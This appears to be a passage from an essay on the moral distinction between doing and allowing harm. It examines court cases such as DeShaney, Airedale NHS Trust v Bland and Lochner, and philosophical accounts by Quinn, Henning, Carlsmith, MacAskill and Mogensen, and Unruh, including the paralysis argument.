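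Justice William Brennan, who dissented, called the majority's starting point, the absence of positive rights in the Constitution, a "baseline". He said he would begin from the opposite direction, with what Wisconsin had done. Its laws channelled reports of child abuse to local social services departments. When the father's second wife and the neighbours told the police about Joshua, the police told the department, and so did the hospital. Anyone who had made a report could feel they had done their part, and if the department then did nothing, no one else would step in. Brennan concluded that children like Joshua might be worse off because the programme existed.

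Rehnquist and Brennan both asked what would have happened if the state had not acted. Rehnquist imagined away the three days of custody, while Brennan imagined away a whole system of child protection, and the facts of Joshua's life don't determine how much of the state's action to remove. Brennan's argument is like the widow's, with neighbours and doctors in Kendall's place. It is stronger than hers in that Wisconsin almost certainly foresaw that people would rely on the department, since its own laws directed them there. But it is weaker in that Kendall had said what he would have done, whereas nobody knows who would have rescued Joshua in a state with no such department, and Brennan claimed only that the harm was conceivable.

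Rehnquist also observed that if officials had taken Joshua away too soon, they might have faced a lawsuit under the same clause for intruding on the family. Here the default serves a different purpose, which is to decide that officials must justify removing a child from a parent but not leaving the child there. Rehnquist wrote that the people of Wisconsin could change their own law to make officials liable in such cases, so he didn't present the default as a fact of nature. In a separate dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that the Court's earlier decisions hadn't settled the matter, and that a judge who could read them broadly or narrowly should choose the more compassionate reading.

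### The doctor and the intruder

Anthony Bland was 17 when a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in 1989 destroyed the parts of his brain needed for awareness. He could still breathe, and a feeding tube kept him alive. His doctor and his parents wanted to stop the feeding, but a coroner warned that the doctor might be prosecuted. The hospital trust therefore asked the courts to declare in advance that stopping would be lawful. The House of Lords decided the case in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993).

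In English law, a doctor who ends a patient's life with a lethal injection commits murder, even if the motive is mercy. But someone who deliberately lets a person die generally commits no crime unless they have a duty to prevent the death. Judges have therefore had to decide whether removing a feeding tube or switching off a ventilator is an act or an omission.

In Airedale NHS Trust v Bland, the House of Lords treated withdrawing life-sustaining treatment as an omission. Lord Goff explained that a doctor who stops treatment allows the patient to die of a condition the patient already had, just like a doctor who never starts it. An intruder who maliciously switches off a life support machine might move in exactly the same way as the doctor, but the intruder's act can't be an omission because it interferes with treatment the doctor is providing.

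We can get both results by asking what would have happened without each person's involvement. The patient would already have died without the doctor's treatment, whereas the treatment would have continued if the intruder hadn't intervened. So we can consistently classify the same movement in two ways. McMahan reaches similar verdicts about the firefighter and the enemy who each remove a net.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson defended the classification with an example. Even if switching off a ventilator counted as an act, a hospital could fit a timer that stops the machine unless someone resets it every 12 hours. Failing to reset it would then be an omission with the same result. He thought the law shouldn't depend on such fine distinctions. But someone who thinks switching off the machine is killing could use the same example to argue that letting the timer run out is killing too.

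Lord Lowry gave a more practical reason. It would be illogical for the law to treat a doctor who abandons a treatment more harshly than one who never tried it, and such a rule might make doctors hesitate to attempt treatments that could help.

Even after calling the withdrawal an omission, the judges had to show that Bland's doctors no longer had a duty to feed him. A person who intentionally starves someone in their care can be guilty of murder, and so could a doctor who let a patient with good prospects die. Lord Goff acknowledged that the doctors' duty was what mattered in the end. Stopping treatment may be consistent with a doctor's duty of care, but the law, for reasons of policy, doesn't allow a lethal injection to be part of that duty.

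To decide whether the doctors had a duty to keep feeding Bland by tube, Lord Browne-Wilkinson asked what gave them the right to do so. Invasive treatment is lawful only if the patient consents or, when the patient can't consent, if it is in their best interests. Once the doctors had reasonably concluded that the feeding did Bland no good, they had no right to continue it, and so no duty either. This argument relies on a second default, that nobody touches a patient's body without authority. For Bland, both defaults supported stopping. A conscious patient who wants to stay on a ventilator would also die without the doctor's help, but has given the doctor authority to continue and may have a right to that help.

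The judges knew that wording could affect how people saw the case. Lord Goff insisted that the question was whether prolonging Bland's life by this treatment was in his best interests, not whether it was in his best interests to die. Lord Mustill avoided expressions such as "letting nature take its course" because he thought they concealed the issues. If the second default is correct, Lord Goff's two questions differ in substance, since the doctors then need a reason to continue. Lord Browne-Wilkinson and Lord Mustill ruled for the hospital but acknowledged that a moral difficulty remained. Lord Browne-Wilkinson found it hard to give a moral reason why the law should permit a slow death from lack of food and forbid a quick injection. Lord Mustill feared that the decision would emphasise the distortions in a body of law that was already "morally and intellectually misshapen".

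In *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), surgeons wanted to separate twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one, who relied on her sister's heart. The judge who first heard the case compared the operation to withdrawing the weaker twin's blood supply. The Court of Appeal held that it was a positive act of invasive surgery, not a withdrawal of treatment, but allowed it anyway. This result is consistent with the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds only that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

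### Mistaking law for nature

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that courts can mistake arrangements made by law for a natural state of affairs. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down New York's limits of 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week for bakery employees. The Court ruled five to four that the limits violated liberty of contract, as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts.

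Critics of *Lochner v. New York* often say that the judges were wrong to overrule an elected legislature. According to Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought their main mistake was to see the market as part of nature, when it depended on the common law, the rules that judges have built up over centuries. Because they used this market as the baseline for judging what the state did, a law that limited bakers' working hours looked like interference, while leaving bakers and employers to bargain looked neutral.

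But the bargain itself depends on law. A baker might agree to work 14 hours a day because he has no other way to eat. He can't take a loaf from the shelf, because it legally belongs to his employer and the police will enforce this. So the state had already influenced the baker's hours before it passed any limit on them. Sunstein contrasted *Lochner* with the Supreme Court's 1937 decision to uphold a minimum wage for women. There the Court described very low pay as a kind of subsidy to employers, since the community had to support workers who couldn't live on their wages. This description makes sense only if we take a living wage as the baseline.

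This argument applies to Joshua's case. Rehnquist wrote of the dangers Joshua faced "in the free world", but Joshua lived with his father because one court had awarded the father custody and another had sent the boy back. A neighbour who took him away to safety would probably have broken the law. It is therefore hard to describe what would have happened to Joshua if the state had done nothing.

Bernstein's article challenges Sunstein's history. There is evidence that the judges thought legislatures could change the common law. In 1917, the Court upheld a New York scheme that replaced the common law rules on compensation for injured workers. But Amar (2018), in *Against Lochner*, doubts that liberty of contract explains the 1905 decision either, because the Court accepted laws against gambling, prostitution and unsafe mines even where competent adults had agreed to take part. Sunstein (2003),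 in *Reply*, answered that he had never meant to write legal history, and welcomed Bernstein's article as a valuable addition to it. He still thought that common law baselines had shaped the Court's view of what states could regulate.

Even if Sunstein is right about the history, a default created by law isn't necessarily arbitrary, and courts may still need one. The 1937 decision replaced one baseline with another. The law also protects some things it didn't create. Without property law, the employer wouldn't own the bread, but a boulder would still crush Victor. So Sunstein's argument is more convincing about wages, nets and bank accounts than about people's bodies.

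### Principled or merely settled?

The UK Supreme Court justified its baseline by reasoning that people generally have no legal duty to start helping, so they should be liable only if their help leaves someone worse off than no help would have. This inference is sensible, but it starts from a view about what people owe each other, so we can't then use the baseline to show that they have no duty to help. Rehnquist similarly reasoned that because there is no constitutional right to protection, the state was not liable for failing to protect Joshua. The outcome in Bland's case also depended on what the doctors owed him.

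That doesn't make the results arbitrary. English judges have used much the same comparison for a flood, a fire and a patch of ice over more than eighty years, and it gave them grounds for rejecting the decision about the helicopter. It is also meant to avoid the odd result of making a rescuer who tries and fails pay for a death when one who stays at home pays nothing. Once the judges have chosen the comparison, much of what remains is a question of fact, such as whether the sprinklers would have contained the fire.

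But courts sometimes do little more than follow earlier decisions. The legal scholars Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel had argued that the special status of the police should sometimes give them a duty to protect people, since citizens depend on them for safety from violence. The Supreme Court held that a 2015 decision had ruled this argument out, whatever its merits, and that nobody had asked the judges to depart from that decision.

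Under the legal default, the police owed Tindall's widow no compensation. That default didn't determine whether the officers were allowed to leave the ice unguarded, and the same judges called doing so a serious dereliction of the officers' duty to the public.

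## Whether the moral distinction needs a non-arbitrary default

A court needs some default in order to decide who pays, and one that earlier judges have settled may be good enough. It is harder to believe that Bob may leave Victor to the boulder, but not push it onto him, only because people have settled on a certain comparison. Sceptics about the doctrine of doing and allowing can turn this doubt into an argument:

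1. The doctrine needs a default, because we can't tell doing harm from allowing it without one.
2. A default can carry moral weight only if it isn't arbitrary.
3. Every candidate is arbitrary, morally idle or already moral.
4. So the doctrine fails.

The third step builds on Bennett and Kagan's doubt that any account of the distinction between doing and allowing could both classify cases as we do and be morally relevant. Even Woollard, who defends the doctrine of doing and allowing, reports wide agreement that the number of ways an agent could have moved, which Bennett's own account relies on, has no moral relevance.

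### Action and inaction

Warren Quinn draws the line between doing and allowing harm without mentioning a default. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), he argues that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, telling the two apart means finding the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If Bob pushes a boulder that kills Victor, his setting out that morning also helps to explain the death, but only because it brought him to the boulder. The push is therefore the more direct contribution, and since it is an action, Bob does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob doesn't put his car in its path, his most direct contribution is that inaction, so he allows harm.

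To say that Bob failed to prevent the death, we have to compare what he did with something else he could have done, but we don't have to know what the default course of events was. Quinn also thought we can tell actions from inactions without further analysis.

One of Quinn's cases complicates the account. You are on a train, going to save some people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on to reach the people in the water. Quinn holds that you kill the person on the track, even though you haven't moved, because the train is acting as your agent. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded if someone else stopped it, you would only be letting the person die.

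On Quinn's account, two passengers could both leave the brake alone and only one of them would be a killer, because they want different things. Most philosophers try to keep what a person wants separate from the difference between doing and allowing. The account also has trouble with the man who telephones his accountant to cancel a payment to a poor village. The call is an action, so he seems to do the villagers harm, although most people see him as merely not giving. A default seems unnecessary for classifying pushing a boulder or standing by, but the usual view of the telephone call is hard to explain without one.

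### A say over one's own body

Quinn also tried to show why the line matters. Suppose a rescuer can reach five drowning people only by driving over someone trapped on the road. If morality were neutral between killing and letting die, the trapped person could refuse only if he stood to lose more than the others stood to gain. But in that case, the balance of losses and gains would already rule out killing him, so his refusal would never make a difference. Quinn concludes that the trapped person's body would belong to the community, because it is his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others.

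This is an argument for a right not to be harmed without one's consent. A flat ban on harming people wouldn't give them a say either, because it would apply even when they agreed to the harm. Quinn holds that rights against harm and rights to aid can't both prevail when they conflict, and that it would be incoherent for the rights to aid to take precedence.

Frances Howard-Snyder objects that we could decide which rights prevail in other ways. We could put the rights of children before those of adults, or rights over the upper half of the body before rights over the lower half. These rules are arbitrary, but Howard-Snyder finds nothing in Quinn's argument that makes rights against harm more worthy of respect.

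The rule about halves of the body isn't really on a par with Quinn's, because it would leave everyone's legs at the disposal of anyone who needed them more, while Quinn's rule doesn't make any part of a person available like this. But the objection does show that Quinn assumes we lose control of our bodies when others may destroy them and not when others may leave us to drown. This assumption can be questioned, since a drowning person may also seem to lose control of their body. Woollard later tries to fill this gap by arguing that being required to help is itself an imposition on one's body.

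### Responsible agency

Samuel Scheffler argued in 2004 that we need some distinction between doing and allowing, even if nobody can agree on how to draw it. His paper is hard to interpret, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two main parts in the argument. First, people who hold themselves to a moral requirement see themselves as having to regulate their conduct by reasons. Second, regulating one's conduct is something one does, not something one merely allows, so these people must already accept a special responsibility for what they do.

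Scheffler then argues that moral requirements must reflect this responsibility. If morality required only that we make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world, we would have to see everyone's agency, including our own, as just a tool for producing good outcomes. But we can't hold people responsible while seeing them this way, because whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming them would do any good.

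This argument probably does not establish the doctrine. Bob regulates his conduct by reasons both when he decides not to use his car as a barrier and when he decides to push the boulder. If he has a special responsibility for how he uses his agency, it seems to cover both decisions. A consequentialist could also agree that blame must be deserved, and say that people deserve it when they fail to bring about the best outcome they can. Even if Scheffler is right that we need a distinction, we may need a default to draw it.

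### Making changes only for the better

Some philosophers give the default a more modest role. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill one person, and a bystander can switch it to another track, where it will kill someone else. Nothing else distinguishes the two people. Many philosophers think the bystander must leave the switch alone, as in Kamm's case with five people on each track.

In 1989, Heidi Malm proposed that if you change who lives and who dies, but not how many, you need a good reason that isn't matched by an equally good reason on the other side. If you leave things alone, you need no such reason. Carolina Sartorio discussed the same principle in 2008 as "moral inertia", but deliberately didn't try to justify it. Malm had defended it by arguing that without it we would have arbitrary control over other people's lives. Henning (2025), in *Killing, letting die, and normative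 inertia*, replies that this argument only restates the principle.

Henning looks for the justification in rational choice generally. Suppose someone is about to give Joel one of several genuine $100 bills, picked at random, and Joel asks them to leave a particular bill out of the draw. If he admits that the bill is as good as the others, his request is irrational. Thinking about alternatives takes time and effort, and here it can't gain him anything. Joel can't avoid the waste by working out in advance whether each decision is worth thinking about, because that would take thought too. A simpler policy is to change things only when the result may be better.

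To state this exactly, let *K* be what the agent knows, and let P(*B* | *K*) be how likely outcome *B* is if the agent makes no further choice. An act *H* promotes *B* at the expense of an incompatible outcome *A* if two conditions hold:

- P(*B* | *H* and *K*) > P(*B* | *K*)
- P(*A* or *B* | *H* and *K*) ≤ P(*A* or *B* | *K*)

According to Henning's rule, an act that promotes some outcomes at the expense of others is rational only if at least one outcome it promotes is better than at least one it makes less likely.

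In the trolley case, let *A* be the survival of the person on the side track and *B* the survival of the person on the main track. If the bystander does nothing, *A* is certain and *B* is impossible. Throwing the switch raises the probability of *B* from 0 to 1 but leaves the probability of *A* or *B* at 1, so it promotes *B* at the expense of *A*. Suppose instead that two people are drowning and a lifeboat captain has room for only one. If the captain does nothing, both will drown. Rescuing either one raises from 0 to 1 the probability that one or the other survives, so the rescue isn't at the other's expense, and the captain may choose freely.

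Henning then adds a moral premise. An act that would be rational only if one person's survival were worth less than another's treats that person as inferior, and is wrong unless some special reason supports that judgment. So the bystander must not throw the switch. Kagan had challenged believers in a constraint against doing harm to "point to something special about doing harm". Henning answers that killing one person to save another is wrong because it isn't better than letting the other die, even if it is no worse.

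The rule seems to give the right result when the boulder blocks Bob's road. If Bob makes no further choice, he will die and Victor will live. Pushing the boulder would reverse this, so it would make sense only if Bob's life were worth more.

But the rule doesn't support the whole doctrine. If five lives are worth more than one, driving over the person on the road to save five would be a change for the better, and the rule wouldn't forbid it. Henning is inclined to deny that we can add up lives this way, but many defenders of the doctrine would not want to rely on such a controversial view. Henning also accepts that the rule doesn't make failing to save poor people in other countries any less bad than killing them.

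Another difficulty is that the default includes whatever the agent will do without further thought. Henning imagines diverting the trolley by holding your breath for 35 seconds. You would normally go on breathing, so holding your breath is the change, and you must not do it. But suppose Bob is already speeding toward the hospital when he sees Victor stuck on the road ahead. If he makes no further choice, the car will presumably kill Victor, so braking is the change. The rule then gives Bob no reason to brake, although running Victor over would plainly be killing him. Henning could reply that driving involves constant small choices, in which case the default is that the car slows down by itself. But then Victor's claim on Bob would depend on whether the car had cruise control, which would be strange.

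### Is it just a bias toward the status quo?

A bystander who won't switch the trolley from the left track to the right probably wouldn't switch it from the right to the left either. This looks like a preference for whatever is already happening, and Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test in 2006 to detect irrational preferences of this kind. Nebel (2015) explains the test in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. If someone opposes a change in one direction, we ask whether they would also oppose a change in the other. If they would, they need to explain why the present level can't be improved, and if they can't, we should suspect a bias. For example, most people who oppose technologies for raising human intelligence would also oppose lowering it, so they need a reason to think the present level is best.

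The test is less of a threat to Malm and Henning than it seems. Bostrom and Ord wrote it for beliefs about which outcome is best, and they argue that the present level of something is unlikely to be the best possible. A person can leave the trolley alone without believing that it is on the best track. Nebel lists some reasons that can pass the test, including the burden of switching, uncertainty about the alternatives and the effort of deciding. Henning's rule relies on the last of these.

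Nebel goes further and argues that it can be fully rational to prefer something because it is the status quo. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings, but customers were upset at losing the old one. Such a preference can survive clear thinking and full information, so nothing rules it out if our reasons depend only on what we would want under those conditions. It may still be rational to favour a valuable thing that already exists over a replacement if our reasons depend instead on what things are like.

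This may be a good reason not to pull down a fine old building for a slightly finer new one. It doesn't help the bystander choose between the tracks, because the people on both already exist. Nebel's argument shows that a preference for the status quo needn't be irrational, but we still need Henning's rule, or something like it, to explain why the trolley should stay on its current track.

### Does the distinction matter to the victim?

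One problem with giving moral weight to a default concerns the victim. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes two cases much like Bob's. Maria will die unless she gets to hospital soon. In the first case, she sees Wilfred lying hurt at the roadside, and he will die unless she stops to help. In the second, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can cross only by running him over. It seems that she may drive past him in the first case but must not drive over him in the second.

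Suppose that Maria can see Wilfred in the distance but can't tell which case she is in. If the doctrine is true, her life depends on which it is. Carlsmith thinks that Wilfred cares about losing his life but has no reason to care whether he is killed or left to die. If he were going to die in an avalanche, he wouldn't give up anything to make it one that a bystander had failed to stop rather than one that a bystander had started. If the difference doesn't matter to Wilfred, it is odd that Maria should have to die because of it.

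We can't reply that Wilfred cares about being wronged, because the doctrine was supposed to explain why running him over wrongs him and driving past doesn't. Carlsmith also considers the view that people simply have stronger claims against being killed, whether or not they have reason to care, and finds that this makes morality seem alien. The objection doesn't apply to practical defences of the distinction, such as appeals to the benefits of everyone following a rule against killing.

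A defender could say that the avalanche example compares only two ways of dying and leaves out what matters, which is how Wilfred's situation differs before Maria does anything. If she never arrives, he will live in the bridge case and die in the roadside case. He has every reason to care which case he is in, and on Kamm's view Maria has to respect this difference. Quinn could add that Wilfred has reason to want a say over his own body while he is alive, even if he doesn't mind how he dies.

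Carlsmith could accept that Wilfred would prefer to be on the bridge and still ask why this gives him a stronger claim. Wilfred loses the same life in either case, and it is worth no less to him at the roadside. The disagreement here seems basic. One side thinks people have a special claim to what they already have, and the other thinks a claim can only be as strong as what someone stands to lose.

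Henning's account suggests that Wilfred could also complain that Maria treats his life as worth less than hers by running him over. Wilfred has reason to care about that, but it is hard to believe that Maria must die to spare him the insult.

### The paralysis argument

The other cost concerns the distant effects of what we do. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, reason roughly as follows:

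1. Almost anything we do changes who will be born. Driving to the supermarket delays other drivers slightly, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg.
2. The people who are born as a result will harm some people and save others, and so will their descendants. We have no reason to expect more harm than benefit, or the reverse.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm, and also stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits.
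4. Reasons to provide benefits are not similarly stronger than reasons to let benefits occur. If you could use a drug to save one person or let someone else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved.
5. If we drive to the supermarket, we do the harms that result. If we sit still at home, we merely allow the harms that follow.
6. These distant effects are so numerous that they outweigh the benefits we can foresee.
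7. So we should do as little as possible.

The effects can be as ordinary as car accidents. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. So about one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. If a trip to the supermarket eventually replaces 10,000 motorists with 10,000 others, we should expect it to lead to about 100 fatal accidents and prevent about 100 others.

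Suppose each accident kills one person, and a death we cause counts twice as much as a death we allow or a life we save. The trip then scores −200 + 100 = −100. If we stay at home and the same numbers of people die and survive, the score is −100 + 100 = 0. The gap grows with the number of people the trip affects, and the benefits of shopping cannot make up for it.

MacAskill and Mogensen offer the argument as a reason to doubt its assumptions, and don't think anyone should actually sit still. They also describe a pair of enchanted dice that will save a life if the roll is low, kill someone if it is high, and earn you a dollar either way. Most opponents of consequentialism would say you mustn't roll them, and a trip to the supermarket seems much the same.

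We can foresee that there will be deaths, though not whose, so we can't dismiss them as unforeseeable. It is also hard to say how unlikely an effect must be before we may ignore it. Any limit would allow us to press a button with a slightly smaller chance of killing a million people. We also can't escape responsibility just because other people's choices come in between, since an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator isn't innocent of the murders.

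### Does sitting still leave things alone?

The paralysis argument itself depends on a default, namely that whatever follows from sitting still would have happened anyway. This is right on Donagan's account, because someone who had lost the power to act would also have sat still. It is wrong if the default is what would have happened had the person never existed, because different people would then have been born than if the person had existed and sat still.

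Bennett's account also seems to block the argument. Hardly any of the ways you could move would lead to exactly the future that follows if you sit still, so on his account you bring that future about. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that you may still merely allow each event in it. Suppose that sitting still leads to three events, and each alternative leads to just two of them, with every pair equally common. Each event happens on two thirds of the alternatives, so you merely allow it, although you bring it about that all three happen.

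MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they aren't sure the argument supports sitting still. Someone lying on another person's chest can kill by not moving, and they can't say exactly what makes this case different. But they think their opponents need to show that staying still doesn't normally count as allowing things to happen. If it doesn't, they suspect that some equally bleak way of life would, such as giving in to every impulse and never making plans.

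Their own solution is to work for the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. We then have a reason to act that is on the same scale as the distant harms. But that reason justifies only actions that serve the distant future, so we would have to devote our whole lives to it.

### Unruh's answer

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, grants that sitting still merely allows harm, and focuses instead on the risk each person faces beforehand. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall, she endangers the drivers below. If she finds a rock there and leaves it, she allows the danger to continue. But suppose she replaces the rock she finds with an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits someone, Ann has done harm to that person, even though she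 did not increase the danger to any driver.

Unruh thinks driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock, because for anyone living 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) develops this into the view that, when behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the calculation above, a death that results from the trip would then count the same as one we allow, and the score would be 0 whether we went shopping or not.

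MacAskill and Mogensen had already argued against relying on prior risks. They borrow an example from Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance that can't stop for a pedestrian if running them over would save more people on board. Everyone would be safer overall, but buying the ambulance still seems wrong. Unruh replies that we should look at each kind of harm separately. The ambulance raises people's risk of being run over, and a better chance of rescue doesn't cancel this, just as a company can't make up for raising our risk of one cancer by lowering our risk of another. If the town bought an ordinary ambulance and trained its drivers so well that ambulances caused no more accidents than before, there would be nothing to object to.

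This is a good answer to the argument about the supermarket, but it depends on how finely we divide harms. If "dying on the road" is a single kind of harm, the town could say that its ambulance lowers that risk. If every way of dying is a separate kind, almost anything we do might raise some risks and lower others. We can't tell from the facts about the ambulance where to draw these lines, so we need a reason for drawing them in one place, just as we need a reason for choosing a default.

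Unruh also considers the objection that someone who drives to the supermarket can be almost certain of having caused somebody's death, even if nobody's risk went up. Unruh thinks the objector must show why this matters on its own. Henning's rule supports the same conclusion, because if the trip doesn't change any particular person's probability of dying early, it doesn't promote one person's survival at the expense of another's.

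### What each side must give up

Defenders of the doctrine can most easily reject the third step of the sceptical argument. Kamm and Woollard can keep a default that already rests on moral assumptions, as long as they can defend people's special claim to what is theirs without relying on the doctrine. Henning rejects the same step by arguing that a default without moral assumptions can still make a moral difference, though perhaps only in choices between equal numbers of lives. Quinn's followers can reject the first step, but they must then say that the man who cancels his payment does harm to the village.

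Sceptics who accept every step must treat Bob's two cases alike, unless they can find a practical reason to separate them. Either he may push the boulder onto Victor to save himself, or he must give up his own life to stop it from hitting Victor. They must also accept either that the bystander with five people on each track may turn the trolley for no reason, or that the trolley's current course matters morally.

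The paralysis argument also forces defenders to give up at least one of three claims: that sitting still merely allows what follows, that doing harm is always harder to justify than allowing it, and that morality leaves us free to live mostly as we like. MacAskill and Mogensen would give up the last. Unruh gives up the second, but only for behaviour that puts nobody at greater risk. That seems a smaller sacrifice, and the exception doesn't cover Bob if the boulder is blocking his road, because Victor is safe until Bob pushes it.
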